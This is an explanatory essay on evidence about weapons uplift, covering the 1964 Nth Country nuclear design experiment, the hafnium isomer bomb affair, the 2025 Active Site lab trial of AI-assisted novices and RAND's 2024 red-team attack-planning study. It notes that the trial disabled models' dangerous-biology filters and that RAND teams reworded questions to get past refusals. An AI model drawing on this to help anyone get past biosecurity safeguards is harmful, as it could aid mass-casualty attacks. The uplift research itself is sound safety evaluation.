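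In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, set out to test whether physicists in a small country, using only public information, could produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes government records, has compiled the declassified documents about the test.

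It chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who at first worked on the problem half-time. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined in the spring of 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of them had worked on weapons before. They could read anything unclassified, and could ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experiments that relied only on published techniques. They received security clearances because American law automatically treated whatever they invented as secret, but they had to avoid all classified information.

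The laboratory took care not to give the participants hints. In *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who helped oversee the work, explained that all communication with the supervising committee had to be in writing, to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The staff also could not volunteer information. Frank compared them to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't tell the tourist he is driving the wrong way.

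The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists submitted their final report in December 1966, after about three person-years. Almost half of that had gone into writing the report and other documents, so the design took little more than one and a half person-years. In April 1967 the laboratory announced the results of a "hypothetical test", based on its own calculations, and gave the physicists a party with a small cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

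### Did the design work?

Censors have removed nearly everything in the reports that would settle this. For years the best public evidence was Dobson's memory of a conversation. He told journalists in 2003 that Frank had taken him and Selden aside after their last presentation and said the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) concluded in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the experiment should not be cited as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. He noted that in the declassified summary only the young physicists seemed sure of their design. Two Livermore scientists, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, wrote a critique for the laboratory. In the fragments that survive, they reported that their more detailed calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures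 and that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected that the bomb would have been much weaker than its designers expected, if it worked at all.

The documents released in 2025 weaken his case somewhat. Frank said in his briefings that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice from 1967 called the design "workable". But the official who wrote the notice had learned of the experiment from a Livermore briefing, so he was not an independent witness. The laboratory also had a loose standard of success. When somebody at a briefing asked what "militarily significant" meant, the physicists replied that they had been told only that a few such weapons should affect a small nation's foreign relations. It seems that experts at Livermore thought the design would produce a large nuclear explosion, and that the physicists were too confident about how large.

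Popular accounts went much further. The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober 2003), the article that made the experiment widely known, described the three as having "no nuclear knowledge", although Dobson's doctoral work was in nuclear physics. Gizmodo later concluded that design expertise was "clearly" not what delays countries that want a bomb. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. The laboratory selected strictly for the ability to do independent research, and he placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

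### An uplift study without AI

The experiment resembles a modern uplift study, with the public literature in place of the AI, except that it had no comparison group. No similar team tried the task using only books available in 1945, for example, so we cannot tell how much of the success came from the literature and how much from talent or Livermore's computers. The physicists thought they had an advantage over the wartime designers at Los Alamos because they knew a bomb was possible and could read two decades of later research.

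There was also only one team, and one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with any success rate from about 2.5% to 100%. This matters less than it would in most uplift studies, because Livermore mainly wanted to know whether such a design was possible at all, and a single success was enough to show that. A failure would have been much harder to interpret, because three people may fail at something that a fourth could do. One of the questions at the briefings was what the laboratory would have done if the experiment had failed.

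Some conditions made the task harder than it would be for a real country. A government could assign more people, who would work full-time and correct each other's mistakes. The physicists also chose the more difficult of two approaches, partly because they found it more interesting. Eby and Germain remarked that a government might care less about scientific appeal and more about "quick results". Other conditions made the task easier. The physicists could use a great laboratory's library and staff, and they reported "possible security leak[s]" both at the laboratory and in the open literature. If classified hints reached them, the experiment's result overstates what they could have done with public information alone.

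The experiment's largest limitation was deliberate. Frank explained that the laboratory had left out the production of nuclear material, which he called the first major technical problem, as well as engineering and fabrication. According to an appendix to the summary, the plant to produce the material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. The experiment therefore covered a small and cheap part of a weapons programme. It offers little support for thinking the rest is easy, and Frank told his audiences that understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints.

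### The designers' judgement of 1987

The experiment was about governments, but people have often cited it in arguments about terrorists. Terrorists might be satisfied with a much weaker weapon, which would be easier to design, but they would still have to obtain the material and build the device without a state's factories. Five former weapons specialists, Carson Mark, Theodore Taylor, Eugene Eyster, William Maraman and Jacob Wechsler, addressed the terrorist case in a 1987 paper, *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* Between them they had worked on manufacturing and engineering as well as theory, so they were well placed to judge the steps that the Livermore experiment had skipped.

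They concluded that a group with no experience of nuclear weapons could build a crude one, but only if it met several demanding conditions, including obtaining enough nuclear material and recruiting people with different specialist skills. They did not think a "fly-by-night terrorist group" could build a sophisticated weapon, although they could imagine it with a state's support. The University of Vermont's debating handbook *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists* quotes the passage about sophisticated weapons, but its title extends that judgement to all nuclear devices and so exaggerates how hard a bomb is to build. Gizmodo made the opposite mistake by exaggerating how easy one was to design.

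Later experts mostly agreed with the five designers about crude weapons. Selden, who became the US Air Force's chief scientist, said in 2003 that a terrorist group could build one if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Bunn and Wier (2005), in *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism*, thought a small, dedicated and resourceful group "could very plausibly" design and build a crude bomb, and saw a very real danger that it would get the material.

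No terrorist group has built an atomic bomb, but that does not show the 1987 judgement was overblown, because it gave neither a date nor a probability. The judgement is useful mainly because it states what a group would need. Burr also regarded access to nuclear material as the most significant barrier. Governments cannot withdraw the physics that Dobson and Selden found in the library, but they can count and guard nuclear material.

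## The hafnium bomb

The United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years after nuclear fission was discovered, and American officials later cited that speed as a reason to take other strange physics seriously. In January 1999 Carl Collins and colleagues, mostly at the University of Texas at Dallas, reported that X-rays could make an energy-rich form of the metal hafnium release its energy early. Some Pentagon officials hoped to use this to build a bomb far more powerful than any chemical explosive. Many prominent nuclear physicists thought the result was wrong, and two experiments with a much stronger X-ray source found no effect. The Pentagon's research agency funded the idea anyway, until Congress intervened.

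### The claim

An atomic nucleus can hold extra energy. Most nuclei that do so lose it in a tiny fraction of a second by emitting gamma rays, a penetrating form of radiation. Those that keep it longer are known as nuclear isomers. The isomer hafnium-178m2 has a half-life of 31 years, so half of any sample decays in that time. Hazi (2006), in *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers*, cites estimates that one gram could release more energy than 200 kilograms of TNT. A gram of uranium can release far more in an atomic bomb.

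The energy normally escapes over decades, so a bomb would need a way to release nearly all of it at once. Collins had been looking for such a trigger since the late 1970s. He had helped show that radiation could trigger an isomer of another metal, tantalum, but the radiation had to carry more energy than the tantalum released. Hafnium looked much better. Collins later put the energy needed at about 10,000 electronvolts (10 keV) per X-ray photon, or particle of light, and each hafnium nucleus would release about 245 times that.

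His team did the experiment in 1998. *Scary Things Come in Small Packages* (Weinberger, 2004), a magazine article by a defence journalist, reports that the X-rays came from a dental machine that students had found at a salvage business, and that the hafnium sat on an upturned Styrofoam cup. The team irradiated less than a microgram of the isomer and counted about 4% more gamma rays than usual at certain energies.

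This was weak evidence. Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) put the increase at less than three standard deviations above what chance would normally produce. Particle physicists usually want five before they announce a discovery. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who was about to become chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, noticed that almost as many of the gamma-ray counts seemed to fall as to rise. He recalls in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb* that the data looked to him mostly like noise.

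The size of the effect was a bigger problem. Three groups of critics wrote to the journal that published the paper, pointing out that hafnium would have to absorb X-rays about a million times as readily as nuclear theory predicted. They allowed a small chance that the electrons around the nucleus were somehow contributing.

### Why the Pentagon was interested

Military supporters imagined a small bomb with the force of a very large one. Its gamma rays might also pass through the walls of a buried bunker and destroy germs stored inside, which became more attractive after September 11. Some argued that the bomb would not legally be a nuclear weapon, because it involved neither fission nor fusion, and that the United States could therefore test it without violating its treaties. State Department lawyers told Zimmerman that this was nonsense.

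Intelligence officials were worried about Russia. They told Zimmerman that the Russians were interested in isomers and had a large, expensive site whose purpose nobody knew, and they inferred that it was probably for isomer research. After Biopreparat, it was not absurd to worry about hidden Russian work. But even a site known to be for isomer research could not have shown that the reaction was physically possible.

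Some of the promised effects were also physically impossible. Zimmerman recalls an apparent Pentagon estimate that a five-pound hafnium hand grenade could explode with the force of two kilotons of TNT. Five pounds of the pure isomer hold only about 0.7 kilotons of energy, so the grenade would have released nearly three times the energy it contained. Others later reduced the estimate to two tons, but Zimmerman still could not see how the soldier who threw the grenade would survive.

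### JASON's answer

Zimmerman thought the idea was bad science fiction, but he remembered that the US Navy had turned away Enrico Fermi in 1939, when Fermi came to talk about explosives based on fission. To avoid making the same mistake, he asked JASON, the group of scientists with access to secret files, for a review. He asked whether Collins had really shown faster decay and whether the proposed explanation fitted known physics. He also asked whether anyone was likely, within 20 years, to produce useful amounts of the isomer or find a practical way to release its energy almost at once.

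In July 1999 the panel, led by Steven Koonin of the California Institute of Technology, answered no to every question. It called the result "a priori implausible" and the experiment "inconclusive, at best". When the 20 years ended in July 2019, nobody had done either of the things that JASON thought unlikely.

JASON also argued that a bomb would fail even if Collins was right about the trigger. The isomer constantly gives off gamma rays of its own, which would set off the reaction too early and scatter radioactive material without much of an explosion. Koonin added that a small bomb would need so much shielding to protect the people handling it that it would no longer be small. These arguments were particularly useful because they would have held even if a later experiment had supported Collins.

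The review lasted only one day, and Collins never spoke to the panel, although two of his co-authors did. This gave his supporters reason to complain. However, JASON suggested a definitive experiment at a synchrotron, a large machine that produces very intense X-rays, rather than treating its own opinion on the physics as final.

### The repeat

Physicists from the Argonne, Los Alamos and Livermore national laboratories did that experiment at Argonne's synchrotron (Ahmad, Banar and colleagues, *Search for X-Ray Induced Acceleration of the Decay of the 31-Yr Isomer*, 2001). Their beam was more than 10,000 times as intense as the dental machine's. It also contained X-rays of every energy in the range Collins had named, so the team did not need to guess which one was supposed to work.

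The team repeatedly switched the beam on for 11 seconds and off for 22. If the effect was as strong as Collins had reported, the beam should have multiplied the rate of decay by about 20,000. According to Collins, triggered nuclei would pass through an intermediate state with a half-life of four seconds, so nearly seven times as many of the extra gamma rays should have appeared in the first half of each pause as in the second. The counts in the two halves of the pauses matched to within 2%. The team also looked for decays that skipped the intermediate state, and found none.

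Collins replied that the triggering energy was lower than he had first thought, under 20 keV, and that aluminium in the Argonne target had blocked X-rays of that energy. The aluminium did absorb many of them, but the team had allowed for this and still found no effect at 10 keV. They then repeated the experiment with a new target that let low-energy X-rays through, and again found no effect (Ahmad, Banar and colleagues, 2003, *Search for x-ray induced decay of the 31-yr isomer of 178Hf*).

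Physicists express the strength of such an effect as a cross section, which is roughly how large a target each nucleus presents to the X-rays. These figures add it up over a range of X-ray energies, which is why the unit includes keV:

| Experiment | X-ray energy | Increase in gamma rays | Cross section (cm² keV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins, 1999 | 20–60 keV | About 4% | About 10⁻²¹ |
| Ahmad and colleagues, 2001 | 20–60 keV | None found | Below 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
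| Collins, 2002 | 9–13 keV | 1–3% | At least 10⁻²³, by the Argonne team's estimate |
| Ahmad and colleagues, 2003 | 6–20 keV | None found | Below 10⁻²⁶ |

The upper limits make these null results far more informative, because they show how large an effect the experiments could have missed. The first Argonne experiment could have detected an effect 500,000 times weaker than the one Collins had claimed, so poor sensitivity cannot explain the disagreement. An extremely weak effect might still exist, but it would be useless in a bomb.

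### Later results in Collins's favour

The 2002 result in the table came from SPring-8, a synchrotron in Japan, where Collins's team could tune the beam to one narrow band of energies at a time. The increase was about four standard deviations, a stronger result than in 1999, and it appeared just above the energy at which X-rays knock certain electrons out of hafnium atoms. Collins proposed that these electrons passed energy to the nucleus. This would explain why the usual theory of X-ray absorption did not apply, and the critics of 1999 had not ruled out a similar mechanism.

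Evgenii Tkalya of Moscow State University then calculated that the proposed process was many orders of magnitude too weak. Collins later showed newer SPring-8 data with a much clearer peak, but Richard Garwin, a physicist on the JASON panel, asked how he had chosen the baseline and what the data looked like outside the narrow range on the graph. Collins dismissed the second Argonne experiment because, he said, its target contained too little of the isomer. James Carroll, a co-author of the 1999 paper who had since left the group, found no triggering in several experiments with new collaborators. One of Collins's complaints about the Argonne team was that it was unfamiliar with the method, but unfamiliarity is a less plausible explanation for Carroll's results.

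Even the favourable data gave little reason to expect a useful device. Collins's team estimated that about one in 600 electron events would trigger a nucleus. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist, calculated from that figure that it would take about 16 MeV of X-rays to get 2.45 MeV back. Livermore later reached a similar conclusion without using that estimate. Hartouni (2008), in *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium*, judged practical use "highly improbable" because of the general physics of isomers, which better engineering could not change.

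### How the money kept coming

The Pentagon got a second opinion in 2002 from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that it funds. IDA's reviewers read hundreds of papers, including Collins's own. They concluded that the 1999 paper "was flawed and should not have passed peer review", but supported further basic research on isomers. The Pentagon office that had asked for the review accepted the advice and decided to leave the subject to universities.

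At the end of 2002, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, set up a panel to study how to produce the hafnium isomer in quantity, before any independent laboratory had confirmed that the trigger worked. DARPA's goals for the wider programme included a trigger that would release more than 50 times the energy put in, according to AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research*.

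In May 2003 Collins told the production panel that the Argonne work was "without merit". Herrmannsfeldt, a panel member, had begged the chairman to invite someone from Argonne as well, but the chairman thought this would be "too disruptive". That August Herrmannsfeldt, four other panel members and several outside physicists asked for an urgent independent review of the evidence. They had not got one by the following May. A spokesman for the Energy Department's science office said that hafnium triggering was a matter for the Pentagon, although the department had paid for the Argonne experiments.

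DARPA budgeted $30 million for the work in fiscal years 2004 and 2005, but cut this roughly in half in the spring of 2004, just after the Washington Post Magazine put Weinberger's article on its cover. The armed services committees of both houses then recommended against funding the programme in 2005, and Zimmerman recalls that within months the law forbade the Defense Department to spend money on isomers. He gives the article much of the credit. The critics' arguments about the physics had hardly changed since 1999, but the people who controlled the budget were now hearing them.

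Until then the advice had mostly gone to offices that did not control the funding. JASON had reported to an arms control official with no power over Pentagon spending, and DARPA had ended its own sponsorship of JASON in 2002. The dispute was also hard for a non-physicist to judge. *The (178m2)Hf Controversy*, a Livermore report, noted that both sides adamantly defended their observations and that an outsider had difficulty telling whether the effect was real. An official who wanted to continue the work could therefore describe the question as open.

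Supporters found some more money at the Energy Department for another test, and Pat McDaniel, a co-author of the 1999 paper, ran it. Zimmerman suggested taking data with no target and with ordinary hafnium, without telling the experimenters which was which, so that they could not adjust their instruments to favour the isomer. The organisers rejected all of this. One of them later wrote that the test had been very successful, but no results had appeared in print by 2007, when Zimmerman told the story. An unpublished result from a test without those controls does little to offset two published null results. In *Superbomb*, Weinberger (2006) reported hearing that DARPA's director had told the supporters to publish in a peer-reviewed journal if they wanted more money.

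Weinberger's book *Imaginary Weapons* (2006) follows the affair from the dental machine to the production panel and shows how officials kept funding the work after each group of advisers rejected it. Zimmerman was one of her sources, so parts of the story rest on a critic's memory, and Collins publicly objected to the book. The published experiments still support her main point. *"Imaginary Weapons," Whole Lotta Fun* (2006), a blog review, repeats a quotation in the book from DARPA's director, Tony Tether, that "no one remembers the failure", which allowed the agency to keep trying.

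### A small chance of a large surprise

Tether had a point, since an agency that funds only safe ideas will miss some important ones. DARPA defended the hafnium programme by saying that a foreign enemy might achieve a "technological surprise". Even Weinberger (2008) accepted part of this argument, writing in *Scary Things That Don't Exist* that exploring hafnium's military uses was not ridiculous at first, despite some scientists' objections. Henry Tizard had made a similar choice in 1939, when he thought an atomic bomb almost impossible but let cheap research continue.

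The argument for funding a long shot gets weaker as null results come in. Suppose an official in 1999 gave Collins a 1% chance of being right and thought the Argonne experiment would miss a real effect one time in twenty. After the first null result, the official's estimate should fall to about one in 2,000. A 1% chance of a revolutionary weapon might well justify a few million dollars for a decisive test, but one in 2,000 justifies much less, especially as JASON had explained why a working trigger would still not make a bomb.

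The comparison with fission also fails because several laboratories had confirmed fission within weeks of hearing about it, while nobody outside Collins's circle had published a confirmation of the hafnium result. The Pentagon drew the comparison in its 2002 list of critical military technologies, where it wrote that "less than 6 years" had separated the first paper on fission from Hiroshima. The gap was actually more than six and a half years.

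Weinberger mainly criticized what DARPA chose to fund. If it feared a surprise, it could have paid an independent group to repeat the 1998 experiment and looked at other isomers and methods. Instead, it funded only experimenters who had worked on the original claim, and studied how to mass-produce a material that she estimated would cost $1 billion a gram.

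## The 2025 laboratory trial with novices

Two short experiments at Argonne could test Collins's claim because hafnium nuclei all behave alike. People differ in skill, patience and luck, so testing whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology takes many volunteers and a lot of time. The largest such experiment took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and let about half of them use AI. Those with AI were no more likely to complete the main set of tasks than those without it, but they did somewhat better on several other measures. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and biologists have argued since then about what held the volunteers back.

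### Eight weeks without a teacher

The five tasks were harmless, but together they used many of the skills needed to make a virus from scratch. The first was a warm-up in handling small amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring RNA, a chemical relative of DNA.

The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four-fifths of the volunteers were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, so "novice" here means a beginner at laboratory work who may know some biology.

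Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the developers' filters against dangerous biology questions turned off. The internet group had search engines, journals and YouTube, but firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. This kept the baseline unusually free of AI use. In an exit survey, only four people in the internet group admitted to occasional use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

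The volunteers worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. The staff told them what to produce but not how, and trained them only in safety. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before handing them to assessors, who did not know which samples came from volunteers with access to AI.

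Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered their main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Registration prevents researchers from measuring many things and then presenting the most striking result as the one they had been looking for.

The researchers changed some criteria later. On the second day, when few participants were passing the warm-up, they let people move on with less accurate results. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for the virus task to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little material to reach it. The people analysing the data did not yet know who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one group. But the overall success rate on that task depends partly on where they set the mark.

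### Four people against five

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result surprised most of the superforecasters and specialists whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

The result is weak evidence against uplift because so few people finished. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting AI's effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

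Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the results for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of novices succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The test was also lenient, since it could detect only a benefit from AI and not harm.

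Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. This gap was wider than among all participants and was statistically significant at the 5% level. Leaving out people who quit can mislead if AI affects who quits, but the two groups lost almost equal numbers (13 with AI and 12 without). People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. AI probably helped novices grow cells, although this was the best result of several comparisons.

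### Analyses planned and unplanned

The researchers planned all of the comparisons above before they learned who was in which group. They also planned to count how many people reached a partial milestone in each task, and on this measure the AI group was ahead on every task except producing the virus.

The most quoted estimate comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. After seeing that few people had finished, they fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at 86%.

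Hong and colleagues concluded that AI's average effect on such a task was unlikely to exceed a factor of about 2.6. This estimate is more informative than the main result, but it depends heavily on the two easiest tasks, whereas a would-be attacker would be held up by the hardest ones. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, and nearly four-fifths of all successes came from the warm-up and from growing cells. Because the estimate is an average, it also gives little indication of what an unusually able person could do.

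In another exploratory analysis, the researchers divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. The steps are not independent, though, because if more people with AI start a task, the AI group will tend to be ahead at every later step too. A better analysis counted each person once per task, by how far they got. It gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

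The volunteers were not very impressed by the AI models. The AI group sent them an average of 23 messages a day, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used AI most were no better at growing cells than those who used it least. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment.

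The models may have been able to give good advice that the novices did not know how to ask for or could not carry out, or the advice itself may have been bad.

### Back to the notebooks

In November 2026 researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, published a closer analysis of the DNA task, in which the AI group had done slightly worse. People from both organisations had helped with the original trial, so the review was not fully independent. The task required participants to make a plan, request materials and then do the bench work. Planning requires no manual skill, so a chatbot ought to be useful for it.

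Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones, according to the original analysis. Only 12 succeeded at the task, about one in five of those 56. It looked as if most people knew what to do but failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the requests against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Many participants had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people followed a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the earlier rate.

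Of the 65 people with AI who failed the task, 17 never requested any materials, 31 followed a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but still failed. The transcripts showed that the models often gave incorrect advice, as Hong and colleagues had also noticed. Bad advice therefore explains some of the failure that the first analysis seemed to attribute to inexperience. It need not explain all 31 bad plans, since participants can also misread or ignore good advice.

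Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit on the success rate at the bench, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better with their hands. If that rate had held for all 60 people who requested materials, about 25 would have succeeded, or a third of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group.

The effect on the main outcome would have been more limited. Only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, so even perfect advice about DNA could not have raised the share who completed all three core tasks above 18%, unless people had used the time it saved them to work on the virus. Still, 18% would have been nearly three times the internet group's rate.

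### Would newer models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made the mistakes the researchers examined. The newer models also coped much better with badly written questions, which matters because novices often don't know what to ask. A repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift. It is hard to say how much more, since a novice still has to ask the model, believe it and do the work.

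Other research on AI also suggests the 2025 result may not last. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer ones. They classed 44% as expired and another 34% as considerably weaker. Most of the expired findings described mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as inventing references. A finding about laboratory work may last longer, because a better model doesn't improve its user's manual skill.

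By early December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. A researcher who worked on the trial explained some of the obstacles in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The researcher recommends a trial about every six months, and argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study well.

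### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

A few earlier studies had also tested people in the laboratory, but they were smaller or shorter. Romero-Severson and colleagues described one of them, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and five had only the internet.

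On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical test then confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without.

These numbers are compatible with a large benefit from AI or with none. If AI had no effect, a gap in its favour at least as large as the one on the first attempt would still occur about one time in four. The staff offered help to anyone who was stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could have done alone. The procedure was rather easy for the internet group, which left little room for AI to improve on their results. Active Site had the opposite problem, because its tasks were so hard that hardly anyone finished.

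The observations were more useful. Early tests used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, because beginners were expected to prefer it to text. People found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model mostly avoided this mistake, but some people said its long answers slowed the work. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argued that a confident mistake of this kind can waste hours in a laboratory, and that skill, rather than knowledge, is often the bottleneck in biology.

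### How hard are laboratory skills to learn?

Scholars of weapons programmes, such as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, have similarly argued that well-funded teams failed because they lacked tacit knowledge. Many people took Active Site's result as support for this view. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), another University of Virginia commentary, compared the trial with a study by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues in which AI greatly helped novices with biology problems on a computer. It concluded that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology were falling faster than the physical ones.

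SecureBio rejects the reassuring version of this argument. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from squeezing a pipette to diagnosing a failure no scientist has seen before. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, learn to follow a procedure reliably in weeks to months, and learn to solve new problems in years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but think the simplest kinds of misuse don't require it.

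As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, they cite the about 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer living things. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because nearly all of those students had teachers. Their argument depends more on the claim that misuse needs only basic skills, which outsiders cannot easily check because nobody should publish the details that would prove it.

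Active Site's volunteers had no teachers, so their results are a better test of how quickly people can learn alone. The results partly support SecureBio's view. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends heavily on hands-on skill, such as keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it within eight weeks. It was also the core task where the case that AI helped was strongest. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, and more of the AI group failed at the planning than at the bench work.

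Only 12% of the internet group and 18% of the AI group produced the virus, even with free materials, a fully equipped laboratory and a lowered pass mark. The trial cannot show whether those who failed lacked manual skill, good advice or time. Some tasks also became available later than others, and nobody could start on the virus before succeeding with cells, so the low success rates are partly due to late starts.

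Hong and colleagues do not claim that tacit knowledge explains everything. They suggest that video may convey some laboratory skills better than text, which would fit the volunteers' preference for YouTube, and that beginners cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. The reanalysis mostly supports the second explanation, because many people carried out a plan that a trained biologist might have rejected at once.

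Neither Active Site nor Los Alamos tested the shared knowledge of experienced teams, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considered most important. Active Site had its volunteers work alone on separate tasks and did not ask them to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. Its results therefore cannot show whether AI would help a group like Aum Shinrikyo organise a programme.

### Are novices the right people to test?

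Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. They argue that trained biologists will benefit from a better model first, because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. By the time an experiment shows that novices are dangerous, people with some training may have been dangerous for a year or more. The critics also point out that past attackers were rarely beginners. Aum had scientists with advanced degrees, and American investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a government researcher.

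The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose that a country has 300 million people, that 200,000 of them have doctorates in biology, and that one person in a million wants to commit mass murder. The country would have about 300 would-be mass murderers, but there would be only a 20% chance that any of the biologists was one. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, each expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each novice. That is possible if a novice's chance of success is close to zero, in which case AI could greatly increase the total danger by giving novices even a small chance.

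The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Studying experts is better for early warning, while studying novices is better for estimating how many more people could become a threat. The post for METR acknowledges that the trial addressed only one kind of threat. It calls for pilot studies of experts but says these would be much harder to run, because there are fewer experts to recruit and success is hard to define when a team is trying something new.

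The critics also doubt that the conditions were realistic. Volunteers could read online forums but could not post on them or email anyone for advice. A real beginner could do both, and might gain less from AI because other people could provide some of the same help. The volunteers also worked for an hourly wage and a bonus for staying to the end. A determined attacker might put more effort into learning to use the models, and could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

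## Written tests and developers' own trials

Most of the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from written tests that people take at a computer. These tests cost far less than the 2025 laboratory trial, and researchers can repeat them whenever a developer releases a new model. They have often shown larger gains from AI than that trial, in which AI did not help more novices complete the main set of tasks. AI developers also use the tests to decide which models need extra safeguards.

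### Two studies from January 2024

The first two prominent studies appeared within a week of each other and tested models that are now long out of date. Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams of three to play terrorists planning an attack (*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 2024). The teams consisted of experts, according to RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Graders scored how likely each plan was to work, and the scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without AI.

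RAND's main comparison was so small that it could easily have missed even a large benefit from AI. RAND recruited 15 teams, and the comparison used 12 of them, four in each of three groups. With four teams against four, a standard rank-based test gives a significant result only if every AI team outscores every internet team. If AI made no difference, one group would completely outscore the other 2.9% of the time. If just one internet team outscored one AI team, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would rise to 5.7%, above the usual 5% cutoff.

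Refusals may also have hidden some of the benefit. RAND's teams used models with their ordinary safeguards, and some had trouble getting answers. A team that has to reword its questions has less time to work on its plan. RAND therefore measured how much a model helped with its safeguards on, which may be much less than it could have helped without them.

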